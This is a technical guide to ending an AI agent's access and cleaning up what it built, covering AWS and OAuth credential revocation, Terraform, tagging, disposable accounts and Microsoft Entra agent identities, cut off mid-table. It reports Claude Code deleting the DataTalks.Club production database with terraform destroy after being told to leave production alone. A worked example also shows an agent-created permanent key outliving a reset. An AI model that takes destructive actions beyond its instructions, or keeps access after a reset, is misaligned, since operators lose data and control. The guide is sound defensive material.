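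## Expiring and revoking an agent's credentials in Amazon's cloud and under OAuth

The AgentCore user ended the runaway loop by changing the permissions of the agent's role. The agent still held valid credentials, but AWS checked the role's permissions at each request and refused the calls to the model. Other services check credentials differently, which affects how quickly an operator can cut off an agent's access.

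### Looked-up and self-contained credentials

Some credentials are random strings that refer to a record held by the issuer. The service that receives the string checks with the issuer each time to find out what it permits, so once the issuer deletes the record, the next request fails.

A self-contained credential includes its permissions, its expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. A service checks the signature without contacting the issuer, so it will accept a revoked credential until the credential expires, unless the service has its own rule for refusing it.

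*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs and leaves the choice to the implementer. In the first, the service looks up each token with the issuer, which requires a message for every request. In the second, tokens are self-contained, and immediate revocation requires an extra channel between the servers. A compromise is to issue short-lived access tokens, so that a revoked token soon stops working. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), a draft standard, defines a list that a service can check to see whether a signed token is still valid.

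### Temporary credentials in AWS

In AWS, a program can take on a role for a limited time by calling the AssumeRole operation. AWS checks that the role's settings allow this caller, then returns temporary credentials. According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, these last one hour by default, with a minimum of 15 minutes. An administrator sets each role's maximum, between one and 12 hours. If a program uses one role to assume another, which AWS calls role chaining, the new credentials last at most an hour.

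AWS automatically supplies and renews credentials for programs on its own machines. A script that an agent left on a rented server can therefore use the server's role for as long as the server runs and has that role.

Temporary AWS credentials stay valid until they expire, but AWS evaluates their permissions at every request, so an administrator who denies them everything gets the same result as revoking them. This explains why AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that they "cannot be revoked" before they expire, yet the AWS console has a button labelled "Revoke active sessions".

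### What "Revoke active sessions" does

AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes what happens when an administrator presses the button to revoke a role's temporary credentials. AWS attaches a rule to the role that denies every action on every resource for credentials issued before a set time. AWS sets that time about 30 seconds in the future because the rule takes time to reach its servers in each region, and someone could start or renew a session in the meantime.

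If an administrator presses the button at 14:00:00, the rule covers sessions issued before about 14:00:30. AWS refuses sessions issued at 13:15 or 14:00:20, but a session that starts at 14:01 works normally. A leftover script that can still assume the role therefore only has to wait about half a minute to get back in. Pressing the button doesn't stop the script or remove its right to assume the role, so the operator has to do one of these separately.

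The rule also misses several kinds of access:

- Permanent access keys. A request signed with one carries no issue time, so the rule's condition never applies to it.
- Sessions of other roles. If the agent used this role to assume a second one, the administrator has to revoke the second role's sessions too.
- Service-linked roles, which AWS's own services use. Administrators can't revoke their sessions.
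- Roles that come from IAM Identity Center, AWS's single sign-on service. An administrator has to end those sessions in Identity Center.

The rule also cuts off everyone who was using the role, and AWS warns that people may lose unsaved work. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes narrower rules that deny a single session. One uses the source identity, a label that the caller can attach when it assumes a role. Nobody can change the label afterwards, and it carries over into any further roles that the session assumes. If the operator's software labels each agent run this way, an administrator can deny one run without disturbing the others, but must add the denial to every role that the run assumed.

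Removing a role's permissions is weaker than denying them. A storage bucket can have its own access policy, and if that policy lets the role read the bucket, the role can still do so after losing its other permissions. An explicit denial overrides the bucket's policy.

All of these changes take time. AWS says policy updates may need a few minutes to take effect, and its *Troubleshoot IAM* advises customers to verify that a change has spread before they rely on it.

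### What the OAuth revocation standard requires

OAuth is the standard that lets a user connect a program to an account, such as a calendar account, without giving the program the password. The service's authorisation server issues the program an access token and often a refresh token.

RFC 7009, a standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, lets a program revoke its own tokens. The program sends the token over an encrypted connection and identifies itself. The server checks that it issued the token to that program, then invalidates the token.

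A server that follows the standard must support revoking refresh tokens, and should, but doesn't have to, support revoking access tokens. When a program revokes a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also invalidate those issued under the same authorisation. On other servers, access tokens that were already issued work until they expire.

To revoke an OAuth token, the program has to send the token itself, so an operator who wipes the agent's files first has nothing left to send. The account's owner may then have to withdraw the authorisation at the service. The server returns the success code 200 whether it revoked the token or found it invalid, because an invalid token needs no revoking. If a clean-up script drops the last character of a token, the server will therefore report success and the real token will keep working.

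*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request in which a security tool sends the server a user's identifier, such as an email address, instead of a token. The server must then revoke all the user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. This would suit a reset in which nobody knows which tokens the agent obtained. But if the agent worked through an employee's account, the request would log the employee out on every device.

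Invalidating access tokens is optional in this proposal too, because it may be impossible with self-contained tokens. The server's success reply, code 204, means that revocation has begun, and the server may send a second notice when it has finished. The proposal was Parecki's individual draft and had no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards. Its latest version expired in August 2026.

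### Access that survives the removal of a user

Deprovisioning, as South describes it, depends on the identity provider notifying every connected system, but some systems don't act when a user is removed. One example is an Elastic product that gives outside AI applications access to a company's search data. Elastic warns in *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* that removing a user from the identity provider does not revoke the connections the user authorised, so an administrator has to revoke them by hand. Tokens then stop working at the next validation. The user can authorise a revoked connection again, but revoking the whole client, meaning the application's registration, permanently ends all its connections.

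Similarly, AWS says that a user who has left the identity provider can keep using an open role session until it expires, which may be up to 12 hours later.

A user can also leave behind access that doesn't depend on their account. Google Cloud has a checklist for departing employees, and most of it also applies to an agent that worked with an employee's permissions. The administrator should replace any keys the person could have copied for service accounts, which are identities for programs. The administrator also needs to separately remove or change database passwords and the login keys on virtual machines. Google Cloud also suggests looking for programs the person installed as a way back in, and for changes to the disk images the company uses to create new machines.

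Programs on App Engine, Google's service for hosting applications, run by default as a service account that can edit the whole project. Anyone able to deploy code there could have used that account to create another way in. If the administrator does not trust the code, Google Cloud recommends redeploying it from a known good version.

According to Google Cloud, deleting a service account's key also does not revoke short-lived credentials that a program has already obtained with it.

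### When an agent's access ends

A single credential stops working when it expires or when its revocation takes effect, whichever comes first. An agent's access ends only when the last of its credentials stops working:

```
end(credential) = min(expiry, revocation + delay)
end(agent)      = max of end(credential), over every credential
                  the agent obtained or created
```

The second line has to include credentials that leftover programs obtain after the reset.

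Suppose an agent starts a one-hour role session at 10:00. Its role allows it to create access keys, and at 10:20 it creates a permanent one for a script. At 10:30 the operator resets the agent and presses "Revoke active sessions", which takes two minutes to work everywhere. At 08:50 the next morning, the script uses the key to obtain temporary credentials lasting 12 hours. The operator discovers the key that morning and deletes it at 09:00, which takes one minute.

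| Credential | Expiry | Revocation plus delay | Stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role session | 11:00 | 10:32 | 10:32 |
| Permanent key | Never | 09:01 the next day | 09:01 the next day |
| Temporary credentials from the key | 20:50 the next day | None | 20:50 the next day |

The agent's one-hour session led to nearly 35 hours of access. Deleting the key was necessary but didn't affect the credentials in the last row. To end those sooner, the operator has to deny permissions to the identity the key belonged to. If the operator had never found the key, the access would have had no end time, because, according to AWS, such keys work until someone disables or deletes them.

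The formula depends on a complete list of credentials and their expiry times. Someone who has stolen an issuer's signing key can produce new tokens that aren't on the list. Expiry times may also be missing, since a program often can't determine when its refresh token will expire. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft from the OAuth working group, would let servers provide the expiry time when they issue the token.

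### How long a deleted key keeps working

Operators usually have to guess how soon a revocation will take effect. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a policy change typically takes two minutes but may take seven or longer. If the administrator instead removes an account from a group that has access, the change typically takes several minutes but can take hours. Removing an account from a group is generally slower than adding one.

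Leon, a security researcher at Aikido, measured how long Google's API keys work after deletion in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials, Leon created and deleted a key, then sent three to five requests a second until Google had accepted none for several minutes. The keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with a shortest time of nearly eight and a longest of nearly 23. During that time, requests succeeded intermittently because some servers had received the change and others hadn't. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of the requests in one trial and 5% in another. A single refused request is therefore poor evidence that a key has stopped working.

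The delay varied widely between types of credential. Service account keys stopped working after about five seconds, and a newer type of key for Gemini, Google's AI model, after about a minute. Google declined to change the behaviour of the slower keys. Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes for the deletion of a slower key to take effect and monitoring the key's usage during that time. This margin is sensible because ten trials may not have captured the worst case.

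Leon found that in projects that use Gemini, anyone who holds one of these API keys can retrieve uploaded files and stored conversations. Google Cloud's checklist therefore understates the risk for those projects when it describes the keys as controlling billing and not access to data.

Even a short delay can matter if the credential can create others. Leon mentions an earlier finding by Eduard Agavriloae that deleted AWS access keys worked for another four seconds, long enough to create new credentials. The operator should therefore check for new credentials again after the delay has passed.

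### PORTICO: permissions that end with a subtask

An agent may need some permissions for only a few minutes of a long task. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*) reviewed 89 sources and argue that systems should decide on permission at each tool call rather than rely on a broad credential from the start. Santos-Grueiro (2026, *Lingering Authority*) built and tested PORTICO, a program for coding agents that does this and also withdraws permissions during the task.

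PORTICO stands between the model and its tools. Someone writes a contract for each task, which lists the files the agent may use at the start, those it may ask for later and the events that end the extra access. In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it through to a second file. When the agent asks for the second file, PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file and certain actions. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the model's options and refuses any further use of it. The file's name may remain in the model's context, but the model can't open the file without a new grant. PORTICO acts only on trusted events, such as a test it started itself, and ignores the agent's own claims to have finished.

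Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs and stayed within the contract. When the agent then tried to read a file again after the relevant subtask had ended, PORTICO refused in every run and the comparison system allowed it in every run. In six further cases, a script tried to write to a file with an old handle. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, while the comparison system carried them out.

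This split follows almost directly from the design, because the comparison system could not withdraw anything. The experiment is still a useful check that withdrawal worked and did not disturb the earlier work in these runs, but it doesn't measure how often agents would misuse old permissions on their own.

In other tests, however, withdrawing permissions left some tasks unfinished. PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs with real software projects, while the system that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. Some contracts ended access too early or gave the agent no way to regain it, and sometimes the agent failed to ask again. Santos-Grueiro prefers a visibly unfinished task to a hidden leftover permission, which seems right for sensitive files but would annoy operators in ordinary work.

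PORTICO's guarantees hold only if every tool call passes through it and it correctly identifies which files and effects each call involves. The contract must also be right, because PORTICO will enforce a mistaken one. If several calls run at once, the system has to check the handle again immediately before each takes effect. Ensuring that every call passes through PORTICO is the hardest condition to meet after a reset, because a background script that the agent started earlier could write to the disk directly.

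### Revocations that never reach the gateways

Larger systems may have many gateways, programs that check agents' tool calls and save copies of the current permissions so they can answer quickly. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens if a revocation gets most of the way to them. They divide the process into six stages:

- C0: the issuer records the revocation.
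- C1: the issuer's software queues a message about it.
- C2: a receiving server acknowledges the message.
- C3: the receiving server saves it.
- C4: every gateway installs the refusal and confirms this.
- C5: no forbidden change occurs during a set observation period.

The main experiment used 16 rented machines. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent revocations to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers then blocked only the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and saved every revocation, so delivery appeared successful to Keycloak, but the revocations never reached the receiver's four gateways.

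After each revocation, the researchers sent 225 calls that would create files or database rows. With four gateways cut off, 112 of the 225 calls took effect in each of the 30 rounds. None took effect when the connection worked or after the researchers restored it. A second set of 16 machines gave identical results. The researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the four cut-off gateways, so the number is not an estimate of how often such failures occur in practice.

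They also tried it with a live agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. The revocation came just after the agent's first tool call. With the connection working, the agent made 31 further calls and the gateways denied all of them. With the connection blocked, it made 344 further calls, which all went through and caused 145 changes. The agent passed only four of 60 task runs, so most of this activity wasn't successful work, but a failed task can still alter a database.

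Liu and colleagues then compared ways of declaring a revocation finished, using eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Counting a saved message (C3) as completion gave seven false results. Counting confirmations from all the gateways (C4) gave five, because some changes had still happened or nobody had yet checked for them. Their full test gave none, but they wrote the cases themselves, and the test covers only known gateways and a limited period.

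In the formula, the delay for a gateway that is cut off has no upper limit, so access ends only when the credential expires, provided the gateway checks the expiry time.

### How short the lifetime should be

The best argument for short-lived credentials is that they expire by themselves after minutes or hours, even if the operator has forgotten them or a revocation message is lost.

They can also interrupt long tasks. Spacelift runs infrastructure jobs for other companies, and its *Managing AWS credentials for long-running jobs* describes jobs that fail after 60 minutes because Spacelift obtains their credentials by role chaining. It recommends that the customer's own worker machine assume the role, which allows up to 12 hours. This gives the job more time to finish, but if the operator resets an agent soon after it starts, its credentials could remain valid for nearly 12 hours.

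Renewing short-lived credentials during the task usually seems better. How long the agent keeps access then depends on renewal rather than on one credential's expiry time, so the operator's software should control renewal from outside the agent and stop it at the reset. The operator can then revoke the remaining credentials or let them expire.

An agent that renews its credentials depends on the service that issues them. If the service fails, an agent with 15-minute credentials will stop within 15 minutes, while one with 12-hour credentials may be unaffected. Revocation depends on the service too. According to the status messages in IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023), changes to AWS users, roles and policies spread more slowly than usual during an incident that December, while existing access worked normally. An administrator who pressed "Revoke active sessions" that day might have waited a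 long time for the rule to take effect, though sessions could still expire without any such change.

Short-lived credentials offer little protection if the agent can create permanent ones. In the worked example, the session ended at 10:32, and the rest of the 35 hours came from the role's permission to create keys. Without that permission, the operator's first action would have been enough.

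## Deleting cloud resources from an inventory: Terraform, tags and disposable accounts

Revoking an agent's credentials doesn't delete the servers, databases and storage it created. To delete those, the operator needs an inventory of what the agent created. A wrong inventory can be worse than none, because the clean-up may delete something people depend on. This happened to the engineer Alexey Grigorev in February 2026.

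### How Claude Code deleted the DataTalks.Club database

Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. He was using Claude Code to move a separate website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS with Terraform. This HashiCorp program reads text files that describe the cloud resources a project needs, then creates, changes or deletes resources to match. Terraform already managed the DataTalks.Club course platform. Claude Code had advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate, but he added it to the platform's Terraform project to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

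Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* gives the sequence:

1. At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, he began deploying the site from a new laptop. Terraform records what it has created in a state file, and that file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform started creating the whole platform a second time.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but some duplicates already existed. He told the agent to find and delete only those, using AWS's command-line tool.
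3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the production system. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. This seemed reasonable to Grigorev, who thought the file listed only duplicates, and he let it run.

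By about 11 p.m. the command had deleted the platform's network, load balancers, container cluster and database. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. AWS deleted the automatic backups along with it.

Grigorev upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS costs. AWS engineers found a backup that his console didn't show and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

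In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev adds that he had told the agent to leave production alone and to show him a list before deleting anything. He was running it in a mode that skips permission prompts. He blames himself in both accounts, but they differ on why the agent proposed the destroy command. In his first account, the agent couldn't finish the job with the command-line tool. In the interview, he says the agent called deleting the duplicates one by one boring.

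The missing state file only caused duplicates. Production was in danger once the old file was back in the working folder, though Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. If the old file completely replaced the newer one, Terraform also lost its record of the duplicates, so any that the agent hadn't yet deleted would have survived.

### What a state file covers

For each resource, Terraform's state file links the name in the project's text files to the provider's identifier. In an example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, the name `aws_instance.foo` refers to the server `i-abcd1234`. The file also records which resources depend on which, so Terraform can delete them in the right order even after someone has removed their descriptions from the project. When an operator runs `terraform destroy`, Terraform checks the recorded resources with the provider,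 shows what it will delete, and deletes it once the operator approves.

Terraform can delete only the resources recorded in its state file, which won't include a server that an agent rents through AWS's command-line tool. AWS also creates some resources automatically, such as the logs of a small hosted function, and these can remain after Terraform has deleted the function.

Terraform can also delete too much, because it deletes everything in the state file, including resources people still depend on. The file doesn't show, for example, that students are using a database. Grigorev kept his development and production systems in one state file, so a single command applied to both.

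A separate Terraform project for each agent or task limits the damage. Grigorev has since given the new site its own project, moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection for the database and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He also now reads every plan and runs the Terraform commands himself instead of letting agents run them. This is probably the most useful change, because the production database would have been hard to miss in a list of resources to be deleted.

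### Tagging each resource with its agent and run

A tag is a label that an operator or program attaches to a cloud resource. For example, every resource from one run of the website monitor could have the tags `agent=site-monitor` and `run=0412`. After a reset, the operator finds and deletes the resources tagged `run=0412`. Unlike a state file, tags work for resources the agent created with any tool, as long as they have the tag.

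Early prototypes of Terraform used tags instead of a state file. HashiCorp abandoned tags because some resources and some cloud providers don't support them. In the website monitor example, AWS lets the operator tag the rented server but not an individual access key or DNS record. The operator has to find the key through the user it belongs to and the record through the company's list of DNS records.

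An agent may also omit tags, so the operator's software should add them. Terraform can add a default set to every AWS resource that supports tags. For other tools, an administrator can write a permission rule that blocks the creation of any server without a run tag. A stricter rule requires the tag to match a label that the operator's software attached to the agent's session, so the agent can't use another run's number. The administrator should also deny the agent permission to edit or remove tags. These rules work only for operations that can tag a resource as they create it.

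Correct tags don't help if the clean-up tool fails to read them. Classmethod's *I tried deleting AWS resources with cloud-nuke (handle with care) time filter* (2026) describes a July test of cloud-nuke, a program that deletes resources from an AWS account. The tool listed no log groups or schedules, although AWS's own command-line tool showed that they existed, and it left out most storage buckets outside one region. Its requests for the resources' tags had failed, and it skipped those resources without a warning at the normal logging level. The fault was in version 0.52.0, and a later version may fix it.

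The same test found a risk of deleting too much. AWS omits the creation time for more than 20 kinds of resource, including networks. cloud-nuke tags these with the time of its first scan and treats that as their creation time. An operator who asks it to delete everything less than two weeks old could therefore lose a year-old network. Classmethod always used the tool's option to exclude such resources.

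A tag also shows only who created a resource. A colleague may have started using the agent's database since then, so the operator has to check for other users before deleting it.

### Ownership links in Kubernetes

In Kubernetes, an object can link to its owner, so that deleting the owner also deletes the object. In a typical application, a Deployment describes the application and creates a ReplicaSet, which keeps a set number of copies running. The ReplicaSet creates the pods, which are the groups of containers that do the work. Each pod links to its ReplicaSet, and the ReplicaSet links to the Deployment. The links include the owner's unique ID, so a later Deployment with the same name doesn't count as the owner.

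If an operator deletes only a pod, the ReplicaSet soon creates another. The operator should delete the Deployment instead, and can choose what happens to the objects below it:

- Background deletion, the default, removes the Deployment at once and the objects it owned afterwards.
- Foreground deletion keeps the Deployment visible, marked for deletion, until the objects that depend on it are gone. This gives the operator a clearer sign that the work is complete.
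- Orphan deletion removes the Deployment but leaves the ReplicaSet and its pods running. This is useful if someone wants to keep them, but otherwise it creates leftovers.

These links exist only if something sets them. A pod that the agent created directly has no owner, so deleting the Deployment doesn't remove it. A simple remedy is to give each run its own Kubernetes namespace, a named section of the cluster, and delete the namespace at the reset. This still leaves behind objects that belong to the cluster as a whole and databases that the agent created elsewhere in the cloud.

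### Giving each agent its own cloud account

An AWS account has its own resources, identities and bill. If an agent or task has an account to itself, the operator can delete everything in it without knowing what the agent created. Innovation Sandbox on AWS is software that lends these accounts from a pool. The University of East London uses it to manage more than 330 accounts for students and staff. Each lease can have a time limit and a budget. An administrator has to create the accounts first because the software can't.

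When a lease ends, Innovation Sandbox runs a program called aws-nuke in the account. According to AWS's *Account Cleaner components*, it repeats the clean-up until three passes have succeeded. One reason is that AWS won't delete a resource while another depends on it, so some deletions succeed only on a later attempt. The clean-up also creates resources, such as logs and database backups. The software now checks that the account is clean before lending it out again.

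aws-nuke's *First Run* shows this on a small account. The program found 13 resources and listed 11 for deletion, including the administrator's own user, access key and permissions. An administrator therefore has to write a list of exclusions. The program then tried to delete the rest without regard to order. Six deletions failed at first, including those of the network and a disk, and the program kept trying.

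Emptying an account requires a list of the kinds of resource that exist, though not a list of what the agent created. For the deletion program aws-nuke, the developers maintain this list, but the program's *Overview* warns that the list probably doesn't cover everything AWS offers. The program also searches only the regions in its settings.

Excluding resources from deletion leaves further gaps. CDDO's *Lease Lifecycle*, documentation from a UK government digital office, lists what its Innovation Sandbox keeps, such as single sign-on roles and the role that gives central administrators access to the account. These exclusions are necessary, but if an agent changed one of those roles, aws-nuke won't undo the change.

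If the clean-up fails, Innovation Sandbox quarantines the account until an administrator fixes the problem. According to AWS's *Administrator Guide*, most failures during an account's first clean-up come from company-wide security services, which create resources in every account. The administrator finds the failed items in the logs, adds them to the exclusions and tries again. Excluding them by name would be safer than excluding a whole type, which would also protect anything of that type that an agent creates later. AWS warns that quarantined accounts may still cost money.

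The obvious danger is emptying the wrong account. According to aws-nuke's *Caution and Warning*, the tool only lists resources by default, and the user has to type the account's name twice before it deletes anything. It won't run on an account that has "prod" in its name or is on the protected list in its settings file. Classmethod notes that cloud-nuke doesn't require such a file, so it acts on whichever account the current credentials belong to.

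### Closing the account instead

An operator can also close the account, which takes away access to its services. According to AWS's *CloseAccount*, AWS deletes the remaining resources only after 90 days. Until then, the customer can ask AWS to reopen the account, which restarts charges for whatever is still in it. A closure request can return a success message before the closure is complete, so the operator should wait for the account's status to change to "SUSPENDED". AWS says closure can take several hours to reach all regions and services.

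Closing an AWS account doesn't end everything connected to it. For example, AWS doesn't cancel subscriptions to other companies' software, and audit trails can keep recording unless someone deleted them before closure. An operator will usually want to keep the trails.

Closing an account after every task isn't practical for a company that runs many agents. In any 30 days, AWS lets a company close 250 accounts or 20% of its total, whichever is higher, up to 1,000. AWS's help site, re:Post, gives the same limit, although another AWS page still gives 10%. At 250 accounts a month, a company could close about eight a day, and beyond that it has to empty accounts and reuse them.

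### The order of deletion

Whatever the inventory, the operator should begin with anything that can create resources again. A reasonable order is:

1. Stop the agent and its leftover scripts and schedules, and withdraw its permission to create resources.
2. Disable anything that replaces deleted resources. An auto-scaling group, for example, keeps a chosen number of servers running, so the operator should set that number to zero before deleting the servers.
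3. Remove DNS records and webhooks that point to the resources.
4. Save any data that people need, then delete the servers and databases, followed by their disks and networks.
5. Empty the storage buckets, and delete those whose names are safe to release.
6. Delete the agent's identities and, last of all, the role that the clean-up itself uses.

Cloud Posse, a cloud consultancy, recommends deleting identities at the end, because the clean-up loses its access if the operator deletes its role before it finishes. It also leaves storage buckets until late in the process because they take a long time to empty.

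Something outside the account can also recreate deleted resources. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Auto-nuke and redeploy development environments on weekly basis* describes a job that empties chosen development accounts every Sunday, including anything people created by hand. On request, another job then recreates the resources defined in the Terraform files. If an agent had added a server to those files and a colleague had approved the change, the second job would recreate that server too.

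Some resources can't be deleted immediately. AWS notes that deletion protection blocks automated clean-up until someone overrides it, and that encryption keys and buckets may have fixed retention periods. The protection Grigorev added to his database would have prevented the accident, but it would also delay a deliberate clean-up.

### Why strangers can take over old names

A DNS record can point to another name instead of a numerical address. In an example from Microsoft, a company creates a web application on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which names it `app-contogreat-dev-001.azurewebsites.net`. The company adds a record that points `greatapp.contoso.com` to that name. Later it deletes the application but forgets to remove the record, which is now "dangling", meaning it points to something that no longer exists.

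A stranger who finds the record can create a new Azure application with the same name, and visitors to `greatapp.contoso.com` will then reach the stranger's site. The stranger can get a valid security certificate for that address, because controlling the site is enough to pass the usual checks. The site may also receive login cookies that the company shares across its subdomains.

To prevent this, the operator should remove the DNS record before deleting the resource. Other computers may keep a copy of the record for a time set in the record, so it's safest to wait that long before releasing the name. Azure offers alias records, which become empty when someone deletes the resource they point to, but these work with only a few of its services. For other resources, Microsoft suggests a delete lock. Having to remove the lock before deleting the resource reminds people to check the DNS record.

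Storage buckets have a similar problem. Traditionally, an AWS bucket's name must be unique among all customers. AWS's *General purpose bucket naming rules* warns that after a customer deletes a bucket, another account can take the name and may receive requests meant for the old one. In the earlier example, an outside reporting tool read an agent's sales charts from a bucket. If the operator deleted the bucket without changing the tool's settings, a stranger could take the name and supply false charts.

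For *8 Million Requests Later*, researchers at the security company watchTowr registered the names of about 150 abandoned buckets that governments and software products had once used. According to The Record, the buckets received more than 8 million requests in two months, including requests for software updates. Anyone else who had registered those names could have supplied malicious updates.

AWS recommends emptying an old bucket and keeping it, so that nobody else can take its name. This conflicts with emptying a whole account with aws-nuke, which deletes the buckets too. Since March 2026, customers can avoid the conflict by creating buckets with names that no other account can ever use (AWS, *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets*, 2026). These names end with the account number, the region and `-an`. An operator who lets agents create buckets should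 require such names.

### Comparing the three approaches

| Approach | What it can miss | What it can wrongly delete | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform state file | Resources created without Terraform, or listed only in a lost state file | Anything in the file, including production systems | Little extra money, but someone has to protect the file and read each plan |
| Tags | Resources with no tag, and those that can't have one | Resources with the wrong tag, or that other people now use | Work to write the rules and search every service and region |
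| Disposable account | Unsupported or excluded resources, and anything outside the account | Anything people have added to the account, or everything in the wrong account | Work to create and manage the accounts, plus charges for accounts stuck in quarantine |

A disposable account seems the best choice for agents that experiment freely. If the agent's credentials work only in that account, neither the agent nor a mistaken clean-up can reach the company's other systems. The operator can still use Terraform or tags to delete one task's resources without emptying the account.

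Grigorev told Rootly that with a larger team he would definitely use separate AWS accounts for development and production. He has kept a single account because managing two is too much work for one person. This is reasonable for a small project with independent backups, but it leaves the production database in the same account as his experiments.

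## Handing agent-created resources to human owners in Microsoft Entra

An inventory lists what an agent created, but someone has to decide what to keep. If an agent built a nightly sales report that the finance team reads every morning, deleting it would do harm. Leaving it without an owner is also risky, because nobody would be responsible for it when it breaks or sends figures to the wrong people.

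Such jobs tend to fail without anyone noticing. TianPan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a weekly reminder. Six months later, the job is still trying to post to a closed chat channel with a key that has since been replaced, and the errors go to a log that nobody reads. A job that succeeds can do more damage, for instance by adding old figures to a dashboard that another team now uses. A user who asks an agent to set up a job gets only a confirmation and doesn't learn where it runs, as they would if they set it up themselves.

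OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security risks, ranked "improper offboarding" first in its 2025 list of risks for non-human identities, the accounts and keys that programs use. According to Astrix's *OWASP NHI Top 10*, the term covers identities that stay active after a company has retired the application or the responsible employee has left or changed jobs. Companies are often unsure whether the identity team, IT or security should deal with an identity that is no longer needed, according to DZone.

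### Agent identities, owners and sponsors

Companies use Microsoft Entra to manage logins and permissions. Its Agent ID platform, which gives AI agents their own accounts, became generally available in April 2026, according to Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026). By mid-November, organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, a related management product, according to Microsoft (2026).

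These accounts are called agent identities. Entra creates each one from a blueprint, a parent definition that can serve many agents and pass permissions on to them. An agent that uses services designed for people can also have a user account.

Every agent identity must have a sponsor, who decides whether the company still needs the agent. It may also have an owner, who manages its settings and credentials. If someone creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor, that person usually becomes the sponsor. Microsoft gives the two roles different powers:

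| Action | Sponsor | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Request permissions for the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Change the sponsors | Yes | Yes |
| Disable the agent identity | Yes | Yes |
| Delete it, with 30 days to restore it | Yes | Yes |
| Re-enable or restore it | No | Yes |
| Delete it permanently | No | Yes |
| Change its settings and credentials | No | Yes |

Microsoft's documentation used to state that sponsors could also re-enable agents. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), from a site that tracks changes to the documentation, records the correction in September. A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake therefore needs an owner or administrator to re-enable it.

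A program can also be an owner and manage agents without a person. The operator should look for such owners during a reset, because a leftover script with that program's credentials could re-enable a disabled agent.

### What happens when a sponsor leaves

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when an agent's sponsor leaves the company. According to the governance overview, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager, but the instructions for sponsor workflows list the transfer as a task that an administrator can add to the company's process for departing staff. Simform, a technology consultancy, concludes that the transfer happens only through this task, and only if the employee's record lists a manager.

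Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* indicates that sponsorship transfers to the manager automatically, but warns that without workflows the transfer happens without notice. The manager could then be responsible for an agent without knowing it exists. An administrator can check what happens by removing a test account that sponsors a test agent. The workflow is worth setting up either way because it can email the manager and any other sponsors.

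### Disabling and deleting an agent identity

Disabling an agent identity stops people from using the agent and stops Entra from issuing it tokens, according to Entra Diff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026). The operator should assume that tokens Entra has already issued will work until they expire.

According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, an administrator can also disable a blueprint, which blocks all agents created from it and prevents new ones. A third option is an access policy that blocks every agent identity in the company. According to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, policies aimed at agent identities do not apply when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, so that access needs a separate policy.

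Deletion is slower than disabling. Entra keeps a deleted identity for 30 days, during which an owner or administrator can restore it. If an administrator deletes a blueprint, Entra also deletes the identities created from it, but Microsoft warns that this may happen hours or days later. Disabling the blueprint first avoids having to wait for that deletion. Restoring the blueprint does not restore its deleted identities, so someone has to restore each one individually. Microsoft also tells administrators to delete the agents' user accounts by hand if the automatic clean-up misses them.

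### Resources these rules do not cover

Deleting a blueprint removes up to four kinds of directory entry: the blueprint, the account that represents it in the company's directory, the agent identities and their user accounts. Anything the agents built, such as a server, storage bucket, database login or cron job, will still exist, and the agent's sponsor does not automatically become its owner.

Some agents have no agent identity. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, earlier versions of Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, may have given them ordinary application accounts, which follow the usual rules for applications. Microsoft began moving these agents to Agent ID automatically in September 2026. A coding agent that uses an employee's own login is also outside the sponsor system.

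In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, all the unpublished agents in a project share one identity. An operator who disables it to stop one agent also cuts off the others.

### Handing over a nightly report

Suppose an agent with its own Entra identity built a daily report for a finance team. At 2 a.m., a cron entry on a small server starts a script that reads the day's sales from a database, gets a paragraph of commentary from a language model, and emails the result to the team. If the script fails, it calls a webhook that starts the agent to repair the script. The agent also made a test copy of the database and gave an outside auditor a download link that expires at the end of the month.

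The operator wants to reset the agent but keep the report, and goes through the items one by one:

| Item | Decision | What to do |
|---|---|---|
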